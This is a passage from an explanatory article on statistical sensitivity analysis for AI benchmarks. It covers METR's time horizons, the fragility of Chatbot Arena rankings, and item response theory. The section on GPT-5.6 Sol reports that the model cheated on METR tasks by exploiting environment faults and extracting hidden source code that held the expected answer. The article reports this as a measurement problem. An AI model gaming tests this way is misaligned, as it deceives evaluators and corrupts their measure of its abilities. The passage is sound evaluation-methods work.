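But people with riskier questions may prefer the new version, and the analyst has not measured this. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum dealt with such hidden differences by assuming that two matched users' odds of choosing the new version differ by at most a factor of Γ, where Γ = 1 corresponds to random assignment. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows, each member of a pair then has a probability between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ) of being the one with the new version. In the worst case, the user who files the report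 has the higher odds in every pair. The largest possible p-value is therefore the probability of 65 or more successes in 100 trials with success probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

For the assistant, this p-value is 3.5% at Γ = 1.25, crosses 5% at about Γ = 1.29 and reaches 18% at Γ = 1.5. Heng and Small (2020), in *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions*, call the crossing point the sensitivity value. A value of 1.29 is low, because a split of 56 to 44 within pairs, instead of 50 to 50, could explain the result. Ten times as many pairs in the same proportions would raise the sensitivity value to about 1.66, but no amount of data would raise it above 65/35 = 1.86.

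Rosenbaum's bounds can overstate how far a hidden trait could move the result, because they apply the same Γ to every pair, even if the trait strongly influences the choice of version among paying users and hardly affects it among others. Heng and Small prove that the bounds are almost always too loose when the trait's influence varies like this. They add another sensitivity parameter for the variation, which narrows the bounds but requires the analyst to choose its value.

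The bounds also place no limit on how well the hidden trait predicts the outcome. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, use two parameters instead. One, RR_EU, is how many times as common the trait is among users of the new version. The other, RR_UD, is how many times it raises the risk of a harmful answer. Confounding, the distortion due to such a trait, can then inflate the risk ratio by at most

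B = (RR_EU × RR_UD)/(RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

Dividing the observed risk ratio by B gives the lowest value the true risk ratio could have. For example, if the observed risk ratio is 1.5 and both parameters are 2, B is 4/3 and the true risk ratio is at least 1.5/(4/3) = 1.125.

To find the tipping point, set both parameters to the same value x and B to the observed risk ratio RR. This gives x² − 2RR·x + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is

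x = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

This number is now called the E-value. For a risk ratio of 1.5, it is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. A hidden trait could explain the whole difference if it is 2.37 times as common among the new version's users and multiplies the risk by 2.37. If one factor is smaller, the other must be larger, as with 2 and 3, and neither can be below 1.5.

The same formula works for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. For the assistant, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.15 to 1.96, so the E-value for the lower end is 1.56. A trait would need that strength to make the result statistically insignificant. This E-value is higher than the sensitivity value of 1.29 partly because Rosenbaum's worst case allows a trait that predicts the reports perfectly.

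Ding and VanderWeele use "without assumptions" to mean that calculating how strong a hidden trait must be to explain a result requires no assumption about the trait, although concluding that no trait is that strong does. Their formula also covers only confounding, not errors in the outcome. The E-value for hidden differences in risk therefore does not account for users of the new version being quicker to report the same harmful answer.

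Whether an E-value is large enough depends on which hidden traits are plausible. Díaz and colleagues contrast two medical cases. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer, a hidden cause of both would have to make smoking nine times as likely. No candidate had nearly so strong an association with smoking. For hormone replacement therapy, observational studies found a lower risk of cardiovascular disease, but randomised trials later found a higher one. A trait with an odds ratio of only 1.13 with the therapy could have explained the apparent protection, although there is still some dispute about the therapy's true effect.

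### Bias-aware intervals

A worst-case bound treats the observed score as exact, whereas an ordinary confidence interval allows for chance but no bias. A bias-aware interval allows for both. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, keep the usual form, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, but replace 1.96 with a larger number. If the bias is at most b in either direction and t = b/SE, the multiplier c is the solution of

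Φ(c − t) − Φ(−c − t) = 0.95

The left-hand side is the coverage of the interval when the bias is as large as allowed. If the bias is smaller, the coverage is higher.

In the earlier example, model A leads by three points. Only A got the point on 65 questions and only B did on 35, so the standard error of the lead is 1.0 points. If the bias is at most one point, t = 1 and the multiplier is 2.65, which gives an interval of 3 ± 2.65 points.

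| Largest bias (points) | Multiplier | 95% interval for the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.15 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| 2 | 3.65 | −0.6 to 6.6 |

Adding the bias to the usual half-width would give 2.96 instead of 2.65. That interval is wider than necessary because it allows for a large positive and a large negative bias at the same time, and the estimate cannot have both.

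The conclusion that A is better holds until the half-width reaches three points. Above t = 1 the multiplier is almost exactly t + 1.645, so this happens at a bias of 3 − 1.645 = 1.36 points. Seven questions with keys that wrongly favour A would produce a bias of that size and make the lead indistinguishable from chance. Removing the lead entirely would take fifteen such questions.

For the leaked benchmark with a two-point bias, the interval's half-width is 4.9 points with 500 questions and 2.7 with 10,000. In both cases, the interval contains the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The half-width stays above two points however many questions the evaluator adds.

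Small differences can also remain undetectable at any sample size. If the bias can be as large as one point in either direction, a true lead of two points may appear as a lead of one. Two equally good models could also appear one point apart, and more data would not distinguish the two cases. An evaluator can therefore count on detecting only leads of more than twice the largest possible bias. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (2026) studies the range below this threshold as a "dead zone".

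#### Weighting sources that may be biased

Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis using Approximate Moment Condition Models*, extend the method to the setting of Andrews and colleagues, where several pieces of evidence contribute to one estimate. The usual weights are largest for the evidence with the least random error. When bias is possible, these weights are no longer the best, and the analyst should give less weight to evidence that may be more biased. In their reanalysis of a model of car demand, changing the weights shortened the interval by a factor of three or more.

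Suppose experts grade 400 answers, with a standard error of two points and no bias, and a judge grades another 10,000, with a standard error of 0.4 points and a bias of up to four points. The usual weighting gives the judge 96% of the weight and produces a bias-aware half-width of 4.5 points. Using only the expert grades reduces the half-width to 3.9 points. Giving the judge about 20% of the weight reduces it further, to 3.5 points, so the judge's grades still help, though the 400 expert grades are more useful here than the judge's 10,000.

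#### Choosing the limit on the bias

Armstrong and Kolesár explain that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the largest possible bias from the evaluation data itself and keep its coverage. A method that seems to need no limit on the bias relies on an implicit one. They advise plotting the confidence interval against the limit, or reporting the smallest limit at which the finding no longer holds.

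Armstrong and Kolesár's reanalysis of Head Start, an American early-childhood programme, shows how much a hidden limit can matter. An earlier study had compared child mortality in counties just above and below a poverty cutoff, since only those above it got help applying for funds. It fitted straight lines on both sides of the cutoff, which biases the estimate if the true relation is curved. Its three versions had p-values of 0.036, 0.081 and 0.027. These rose to 0.100, 0.125 and 0.047 after Armstrong and Kolesár allowed for the curvature that would justify each version's choice of counties, and even these limits on the curvature were optimistic.

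A limit on the size of a departure can come from cases where no effect should exist. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, studies comparisons between a region that adopted a policy and a weighted mix of regions the policy did not affect. He calculates how sharply the gap between the two could have bent without the policy before the result no longer holds. He then compares this with the bends in placebo tests, which treat unaffected regions as if they had adopted the policy. His estimate for German reunification would hold even with a sharper bend than any in the placebo tests. The well-known result for California's tobacco law depends on a limit that most of the placebos exceed. A limit can also come from the absence of an effect that the bias would have produced.

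### The objection that worst-case bounds are too wide

Judging from past audits, up to about 40% of the items in an unaudited benchmark could be faulty. The worst-case bounds for a score of 80% would then run from 40% to 100%, a range too wide to help choose between models. The worst case also requires nearly every fault to push the score in the same direction, which rarely happens.

In the published version of their paper, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), Horowitz and Manski argue that when data may be faulty, estimating the bounds is more natural than giving a single number that the data cannot determine. They do not claim that the extremes are likely. Reporting 80% as the true accuracy also requires an assumption, namely that the faults cancel out exactly or do not exist. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003)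 makes the general point that inference always requires assumptions as well as data. The evaluator can start from the widest range and add assumptions one at a time.

For the score of 80% with at most 5% faulty questions, the ranges shrink as follows.

| Assumption | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|
| None about what the faults do | 75% to 85% |
| Faults are unrelated to whether the model answers correctly | 78.9% to 84.2% |
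| The model gets a point on at most one in 20 faulty questions | 79.75% to 85% |
| Both of these | 80% to 84.2% |
| Both, and exactly 5% of the questions are faulty | 83.9% to 84.2% |

The last range is only 0.3 points wide, but each assumption behind it can fail. For instance, a model that has memorised wrong keys gets the point far more often than one time in 20. Faults may be more common on hard questions. An exact figure of 5% would need a complete audit without reviewer error, after which the evaluator could correct the questions and would not need bounds.

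Assumptions about the size of a departure are easier to defend when they come from measurements. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) consider language models that label data whose correct labels are unknown. Without a limit on the labelling errors, the true share of positive cases could be anything from 0 to 100%. Adding more models does not by itself narrow this range, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Assuming that positive cases are at least as likely as negative cases to be labelled positive does not narrow it either, because labels unrelated to the truth would also satisfy this assumption.

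Calibrating the judge against known answers narrows the range considerably. If the judge accepts at least 90% of right answers, rejects at least 90% of wrong ones, and accepts 80% of all answers, the true accuracy is at most 0.80/0.90 = 88.9%. It rejects the other 20%, so at most 0.20/0.90 = 22.2% of the answers are wrong, and the accuracy is at least 77.8%. These limits do not require the judge's errors to be independent, but both 90% rates must hold for the answers being evaluated. Chen and colleagues recommend using the lower confidence limits from the calibration for these rates.

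They also found that evaluators can narrow the range by keeping more information. In a test with three models that labelled toxic comments, they calibrated each model separately and kept track of which model gave which label. This roughly halved the width of the range compared with counting the models' votes.

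## Sensitivity analysis of METR's time horizons and of chatbot rankings

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it with a given reliability. To calculate this from passes and failures, METR needs an estimate of each task's length and a curve that relates success to length, and both can be slightly wrong. In March 2026, METR examined how much its choices affected its results, mainly for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, about 12 hours.

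### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR assumes that a model passes a task of length t with probability

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

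Plotted against the logarithm of t, this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from 1 for very short tasks to 0 for very long ones. METR fits h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success declines with length. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

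t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Its curve predicts pass rates of 98% on one-minute tasks, 91% on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the curve at low pass rates.

The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. A researcher at METR points out that better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon by making the whole curve shallower.

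METR calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from METR's own data and refits the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The bootstrap shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite. It uses the same type of curve and the same task lengths every time, so it can miss an error in either.

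### The regularisation mistake

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code contained an error of this kind. When it fitted each curve, it subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates when data are scarce. This one made every curve slightly too shallow by pulling its slope towards zero.

Suppose a strong model passes 75% of two-hour tasks and the fitted curve must go through that point. The odds of success there are 3 to 1, so the 50% horizon is 2 × 3^(1/β) hours. With β = 0.7 this is 9.6 hours. With β = 0.6 the curve is shallower and reaches 50% later, at 12.5 hours.

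A weak model fails most of the suite, so its curve reaches 50% only when extended towards shorter tasks. If the model passes 25% of two-minute tasks, the same change in slope lowers its 50% horizon from 25 to 19 seconds. The penalty therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Failures on very short tasks

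The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. Maximum likelihood gives these unexpected failures a lot of weight. A failure to which the curve assigns a probability of one in a thousand lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so the failures make the fitted curve shallower, which again pushes the 50% horizon up.

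METR tested this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strictly better results lowered this estimate of ability, which shows that the curve does not fit the data well across the whole range. The 50% horizons of other models fell much less, probably because those models fail enough of the tasks in the suite.

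### Other curves

METR then tried about a dozen alternatives. Several were changes to the logistic model:

- A common slope for all models, instead of a separate one for each.
- A reliability ceiling, which multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks.
- A Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis, which treats a failed task like a death.
- A Cauchy curve, which approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly.
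- Least squares instead of maximum likelihood, which reduces the influence of surprising failures.

Other methods, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, did not assume a formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally varied less.

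METR used cross-validation to compare how well the curves predict new data. It left out one family of tasks, fitted a model's curve to the rest and predicted the model's success on the missing family, then repeated this for every family and model. Leaving out single tasks would have made prediction too easy, because similar tasks would have remained in the data used for fitting. The common slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, apparently because the noise in estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the information gained.

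With a common slope, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours instead of 12. Cross-validation is a good reason to take that figure seriously, but it mainly tests predictions at task lengths where the suite has many tasks. It is a weaker test of where a strong model's curve reaches 50%, because few tasks are that long. The common slope also comes partly from weaker models, whose success may decline differently with task length.

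### Noise in the task lengths

METR pays professionals to complete the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR compared people's times on the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length. It also compared estimates with later measurements and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

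Because of these errors, the longest tasks in the suite tend to be shorter than their labels. Suppose several tasks take ten hours, but METR labels them anywhere from 5 to 20. The ones labelled 20 will be counted among the longest in the suite, and a strong model that passes them gets credit for 20-hour tasks, which raises its 50% horizon. The same noise lowers 80% horizons, because a long task mislabelled as short makes the model look unreliable on short tasks.

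As a simple check, METR capped task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that a few gross overestimates of task length do not explain the long horizons. But a horizon above eight hours is longer than any task in the capped data, so it comes entirely from extrapolating the fitted curve. The cap also does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

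#### Adding noise to estimate its effect

SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", is a more ambitious method. Nobody can remove the noise from the lengths, but an analyst can add more, observe what happens and extend the trend backwards. METR did this in four steps:

1. It estimated the existing noise. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.78²/n for a task that n people had completed and 1.05² for an estimated length.
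2. It added random noise with λ times this variance and created 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ.
3. It refitted the time horizons and described their average growth by the formula H(λ) = H(0) × exp(bλ), where H(0) is the original horizon.
4. It set λ to −1. The total variance is 1 + λ times the original, so this value corresponds to no noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6 and the standard logistic curve, the horizon without noise was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than with noise. This implies that b is about 0.45 and that doubling the noise variance raises the horizon by about 57% on average. In individual simulations, the same extra noise raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

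The last step is the weakest because there are no data for negative λ. A straight line through the same two points (no change at λ = 0 and a 57% rise at λ = 1) would give a horizon of about 5 hours. METR says it cannot rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

The adjustment also brings the curves closer together. The table's values before SIMEX are calculated from the adjusted values and percentage changes that METR reports for Claude Opus 4.6.

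| Curve | 50% horizon before SIMEX (hours) | 50% horizon after SIMEX (hours) | 80% horizon before SIMEX (minutes) | 80% horizon after SIMEX (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 | 7.6 | 70 | 76 |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 77 | 85 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 96 | 90 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 68 | 74 |

The common slope gives a much lower 50% horizon than the other curves before the adjustment but a slightly higher one afterwards. This suggests that the effects of curve choice and noise interact. Noisy lengths make success appear to decline more gradually, and a curve with its own slope can fit that false pattern. An evaluator should therefore not add separate reductions for the curve and the noise as if they were independent.

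METR's task lengths may also be consistently too short. METR's researcher notes that arithmetic means of people's times would be about 25% longer than geometric means, and that METR ignores people's failed attempts, although a failure after several hours suggests a long task. Longer task lengths would raise the horizons. SIMEX adjusts only for random noise, so it cannot detect such errors.

### The choice of tasks

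METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices. Its confidence intervals have typically run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, and most of the alternative results lie inside them. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, slightly more than the SIMEX adjustment does.

When METR changed its task suite and infrastructure in January 2026, its time horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 (METR, 2026). The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

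An alternative result inside the confidence interval can still matter, because the interval covers chance in the selection of tasks, while noisy task lengths and shallow curves push the 50% horizons of the strongest models mainly upwards. METR also warns that the time people need for a task is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third.

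### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, a decision about scoring changed a time horizon far more than any choice of curve did. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same basic harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

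| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Successes | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend for its conclusions about the model.

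The best way to score cheating attempts depends on what is being estimated. If it is how often the agent completes a task within the rules, a cheating attempt is a failure. If it is what the model is capable of, some of those attempts might have succeeded without cheating, and nobody knows how many. Counting them all as failures or all as successes then resembles the worst-case bounds of Horowitz and Manski.

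Unlike a share of correct answers, a time horizon does not always rise with each additional success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted its short tasks as passes. The true value could therefore lie outside the range between the two extreme scorings, although this is unlikely if most of the cheating was on long tasks.

Leaving the attempts out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not have solved. It also left several informative long tasks without any data, which helps explain the very wide interval. Undetected cheating is a further problem, because it counts as success under all three treatments.

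### Later changes to METR's evaluations

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite described here. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing a set of conceptual arguments.

An updated time horizon chart followed in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Longer tasks provide the data that the fit for Claude Opus 4.6 lacked, but they are harder to time, so noise will remain a problem if METR has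 to estimate most of their lengths.

### Whether the data can distinguish growth curves

METR is mainly interested in how quickly the horizon grows, and many errors affect this growth rate less than they affect a single model's horizon. If every task length were 25% too short, all horizons would shift by the same factor and the doubling time would not change. Errors that affect only recent models do change it. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 36% reduction for the latest model is equivalent to about 84 days of progress. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is equivalent to about 600 days.

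The SIMEX adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so applying it would slow the most recent part of the trend. Most of the longer tasks also lack measured times, and METR's researcher reports a colleague's concern that a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

METR fits an exponential trend. For models from 2019 to March 2025, it found that this fit the data much better than linear growth in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. An independent reanalysis of the newer data estimated a separate difficulty for each task and fitted four curves to the models' abilities over time: one equivalent to exponential growth, two that accelerate beyond it and one that levels off. All four predicted the existing data about equally well, and adding older models did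 not clearly show which predicted better. Their forecasts differed greatly, though, and the curve that levels off almost never reached a horizon of one month.

These results are compatible, because METR ruled out curves that differ greatly from an exponential over the observed period, while the reanalysis found that milder departures fit the data as well as an exponential does. METR rejects a curve that levels off because no slowdown is visible, and adds that small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence against a ceiling.

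Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve, which is unresolved. According to a METR researcher, changing the assumed rate at which doublings speed up in the AI Futures timelines model, which uses METR's trend, can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. An evaluator can use the trend to describe progress so far with some confidence, but a forecast that extends it should show the results for several curves.

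### How votes become a chatbot ranking

Chatbot rankings rely on a different assumed model. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for one of two models or for a tie. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sport, gives each model i a single score θᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 0.2 has about a 55% chance. Chatbot Arena finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable and ranks the models by those scores. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model.

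Since the scores are fitted together, the order of two leading models also depends on votes that compare them with other models. A loss to a much weaker model lowers a leading model's score more than a loss to an equal does, because it is a less likely result.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top of such a ranking. Trying every combination is impossible, since even pairs of votes from 57,477 number more than 1.6 billion. They used a faster method:

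1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take a pair of models, starting with the smallest gap in scores, and calculate how much each vote contributes to the leader's advantage. This is a first-order approximation, the same slope calculation as in local sensitivity analysis, but with respect to the weight of each vote.
3. Remove the votes with the largest contributions, up to a chosen share of the total.
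4. Refit the model without them and check whether the order has changed.

The approximation only selects the votes. The new ranking comes from an exact refit, so any reversal that Huang and colleagues report did occur in the refitted data. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

### Which rankings changed

Removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) on Chatbot Arena swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a far weaker model. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers, and it rated the runner-up's answer clearly better each time. But the method selects votes that have a large effect on the ranking, so it will tend to pick upsets. Finding two odd votes this way does not show that odd votes are common.

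| Ranking | Who judged | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes or games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
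| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's tennis (ATP) | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was the most stable of the chatbot rankings. It uses 80 carefully designed questions, and its human judges are mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and better questions explain its stability. The human judges cannot be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly stable when a language model judged the answers.

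The percentages also exaggerate the contrast, although 92 votes is still far more than two. MT-bench compares only six models, so a much larger share of its votes involves the top two. It also has fewer votes, so removing the same number gives a higher percentage.

The small gap between the top models is probably the main reason Chatbot Arena's ranking is fragile, but perhaps not the only one. When Huang and colleagues removed every match with the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, which is still only about 0.1% of the original votes.

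#### Why the method can miss fragile rankings

Each number in the table is a count of votes whose removal changes the leader, but removing a smaller set might also change it. The method can miss a smaller set because it measures each vote's influence with all the other votes still in the data. When several votes support the same result, removing any one of them can change little even though removing them together changes a lot, an effect statisticians call masking.

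So a ranking may still be fragile even if the method finds no set of votes that changes it. A step-by-step version, which removes the most influential vote, refits and repeats, can find some of the sets the method misses. Huang and colleagues did not use it because they only needed to show that fragile rankings exist. MT-bench's apparent stability when 1% of its votes are removed is therefore weaker evidence than Chatbot Arena's instability.

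### What a changed leader shows in a near tie

If two models are almost tied, removing a few votes will reverse their order even if every vote is sound. Random removals indicate how close the two GPT-4 previews were. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes 100 times. The leader stayed the same in 77 of those trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials.

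Removing a random share α of independent votes typically shifts the estimated lead by about √α standard errors, so removing 1% shifts it by about 0.1 standard errors. If the leader changes in 23% of those trials, its original lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The trials that removed 0.1% of votes imply a lead of about 0.06 standard errors. Either estimate means the two models were tied, as an ordinary confidence interval for the difference between them would also have shown.

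Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks that account for statistical uncertainty. Two models can share a rank if their confidence intervals overlap. Under these ranks, changing the set of models in first place took 29 votes instead of two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the fragility is not just a result of ignoring statistical uncertainty. But these ranks also depend on a cutoff, so a small change in the data can move a model into or out of the top set if its interval barely misses or barely overlaps the leader's.

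The check is more informative when a lead is clearly larger than chance would produce. Suppose n users compare only models A and B, and A wins a share ½ + d of the votes. A leads by 2dn votes, so removing slightly more than that number of A's wins reverses the order. The standard error of A's share is about 1/(2√n), so its lead in standard errors is z = 2d√n. The share of votes that must go is therefore

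2d = z/√n

Removing about 6.2% of 1,000 votes, 2.0% of 10,000 or 0.2% of a million would reverse a lead that is just significant (z = 1.96). A small percentage does not by itself mean that a lead is due to chance. With a million votes, a model that wins 50.2% of them is four standard errors ahead, yet removing about 0.4% of the votes would reverse the order.

A small systematic departure could still have produced that lead, for example if about 4,000 of the million votes came from an organised group of the model's supporters. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed Chatbot Arena's top rankings. The number of votes to remove is thus a tipping point for careless or dishonest votes that favour one model.

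## Testing the residuals for signs of a departure

Evaluators next check the residuals for signs of a departure, because sensitivity analysis cannot show whether one exists. The residuals scatter at random if the assumed model holds, but a systematic departure often leaves a pattern in them.

### The Rasch model

To calculate residuals for a benchmark, an evaluator needs a prediction for every answer to every question. The Rasch model provides one. It assumes that model i answers question j correctly with probability

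P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second chatbot. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. (The unit is called a logit.) METR's curve also has this form if all models share a slope and a task's difficulty is the logarithm of its length.

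The Rasch model is the simplest case of item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. Other models in the family have more parameters for each question, such as how steeply the probability of success rises with ability, a minimum probability to account for lucky guesses, or a maximum below 100%.

Evaluators who treat the average score as a complete summary of a model's ability rely on the Rasch model even if they never fit it. Truong and colleagues prove this, assuming that answers are independent once ability is fixed. Suppose two sets of answers have the same total and differ only on questions j and k, with one set correct on j and the other correct on k. If the total contains all the information the answers give about ability, the ratio of the two sets' probabilities cannot depend on ability. That ratio is the odds of success on j divided by the odds on k. As ability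 rises, the log-odds of success must therefore rise by the same amount on every question, which is the Rasch formula. An evaluator who only wants the share of correct answers on exactly these questions does not need to assume the Rasch model.

### Residuals for four questions

Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The residual is x − p, where p is the predicted probability. A failure is unremarkable if the chance of success was 50% and surprising if it was 95%, so analysts divide the residual by its standard deviation:

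z = (x − p)/√(p(1 − p))

Two statistics summarise these values for each question. As *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* explains, both have an expected value of 1.

- Outfit is the average of z² over the models.
- Infit is the sum of (x − p)² divided by the sum of p(1 − p).

Suppose a large benchmark has already provided the abilities of five models, from 2 for model A down to −2 for model E, and the difficulties of four questions. The table gives z for each answer, with a plus sign if the answer was right.

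| Question | Difficulty | A (2) | B (1) | C (0) | D (−1) | E (−2) | Infit | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +0.22 | +0.37 | −1.65 | +1.00 | −0.61 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.37 | +0.61 | +1.00 | −0.61 | −0.37 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.72 | −1.65 | +1.00 | +1.65 | −0.37 | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.61 | +1.00 | −0.61 | −0.37 | −0.22 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

On question 3, the two strongest models failed while two weaker ones succeeded, as they might if the answer key were wrong. Linacre, in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, considers outfit values between 0.5 and 1.5 productive for measurement, and question 3 is far above that range. Low values mean the answers are more regular than the statistical model predicts. On question 2, every model above a certain ability succeeded and every model below it failed. This pattern is common with only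 five models, and a sound question of that difficulty would produce an outfit as low as 0.40 about 41% of the time.

Infit and outfit weight the answers differently. *Fit diagnosis*, a guide to the Winsteps Rasch software, describes outfit as more sensitive to unexpected answers on questions that are very easy or very hard for a model. If a model fails a question five logits below its ability, z² for that answer is 148. With 100 models, this one failure raises the question's outfit by about 1.5, but raises its infit by only 0.1 if p(1 − p) averages 0.1. A high outfit with a normal infit therefore often comes from one or two odd answers, which an evaluator can read individually.

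### The order of the checks

It is best to check the questions first, because one faulty question can make a sound model look odd. Model A's outfit is 1.99 over the four questions but 0.18 without question 3.

#### Models

Once faulty questions have been identified, unusually high agreement with their wrong answer keys can be a sign that a model saw the benchmark data in training or was tuned too closely to the benchmark. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) measured how often reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with answer keys that appeared to be wrong. Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. Either explanation may apply to Skywork-Reward V2, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

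#### Groups of questions

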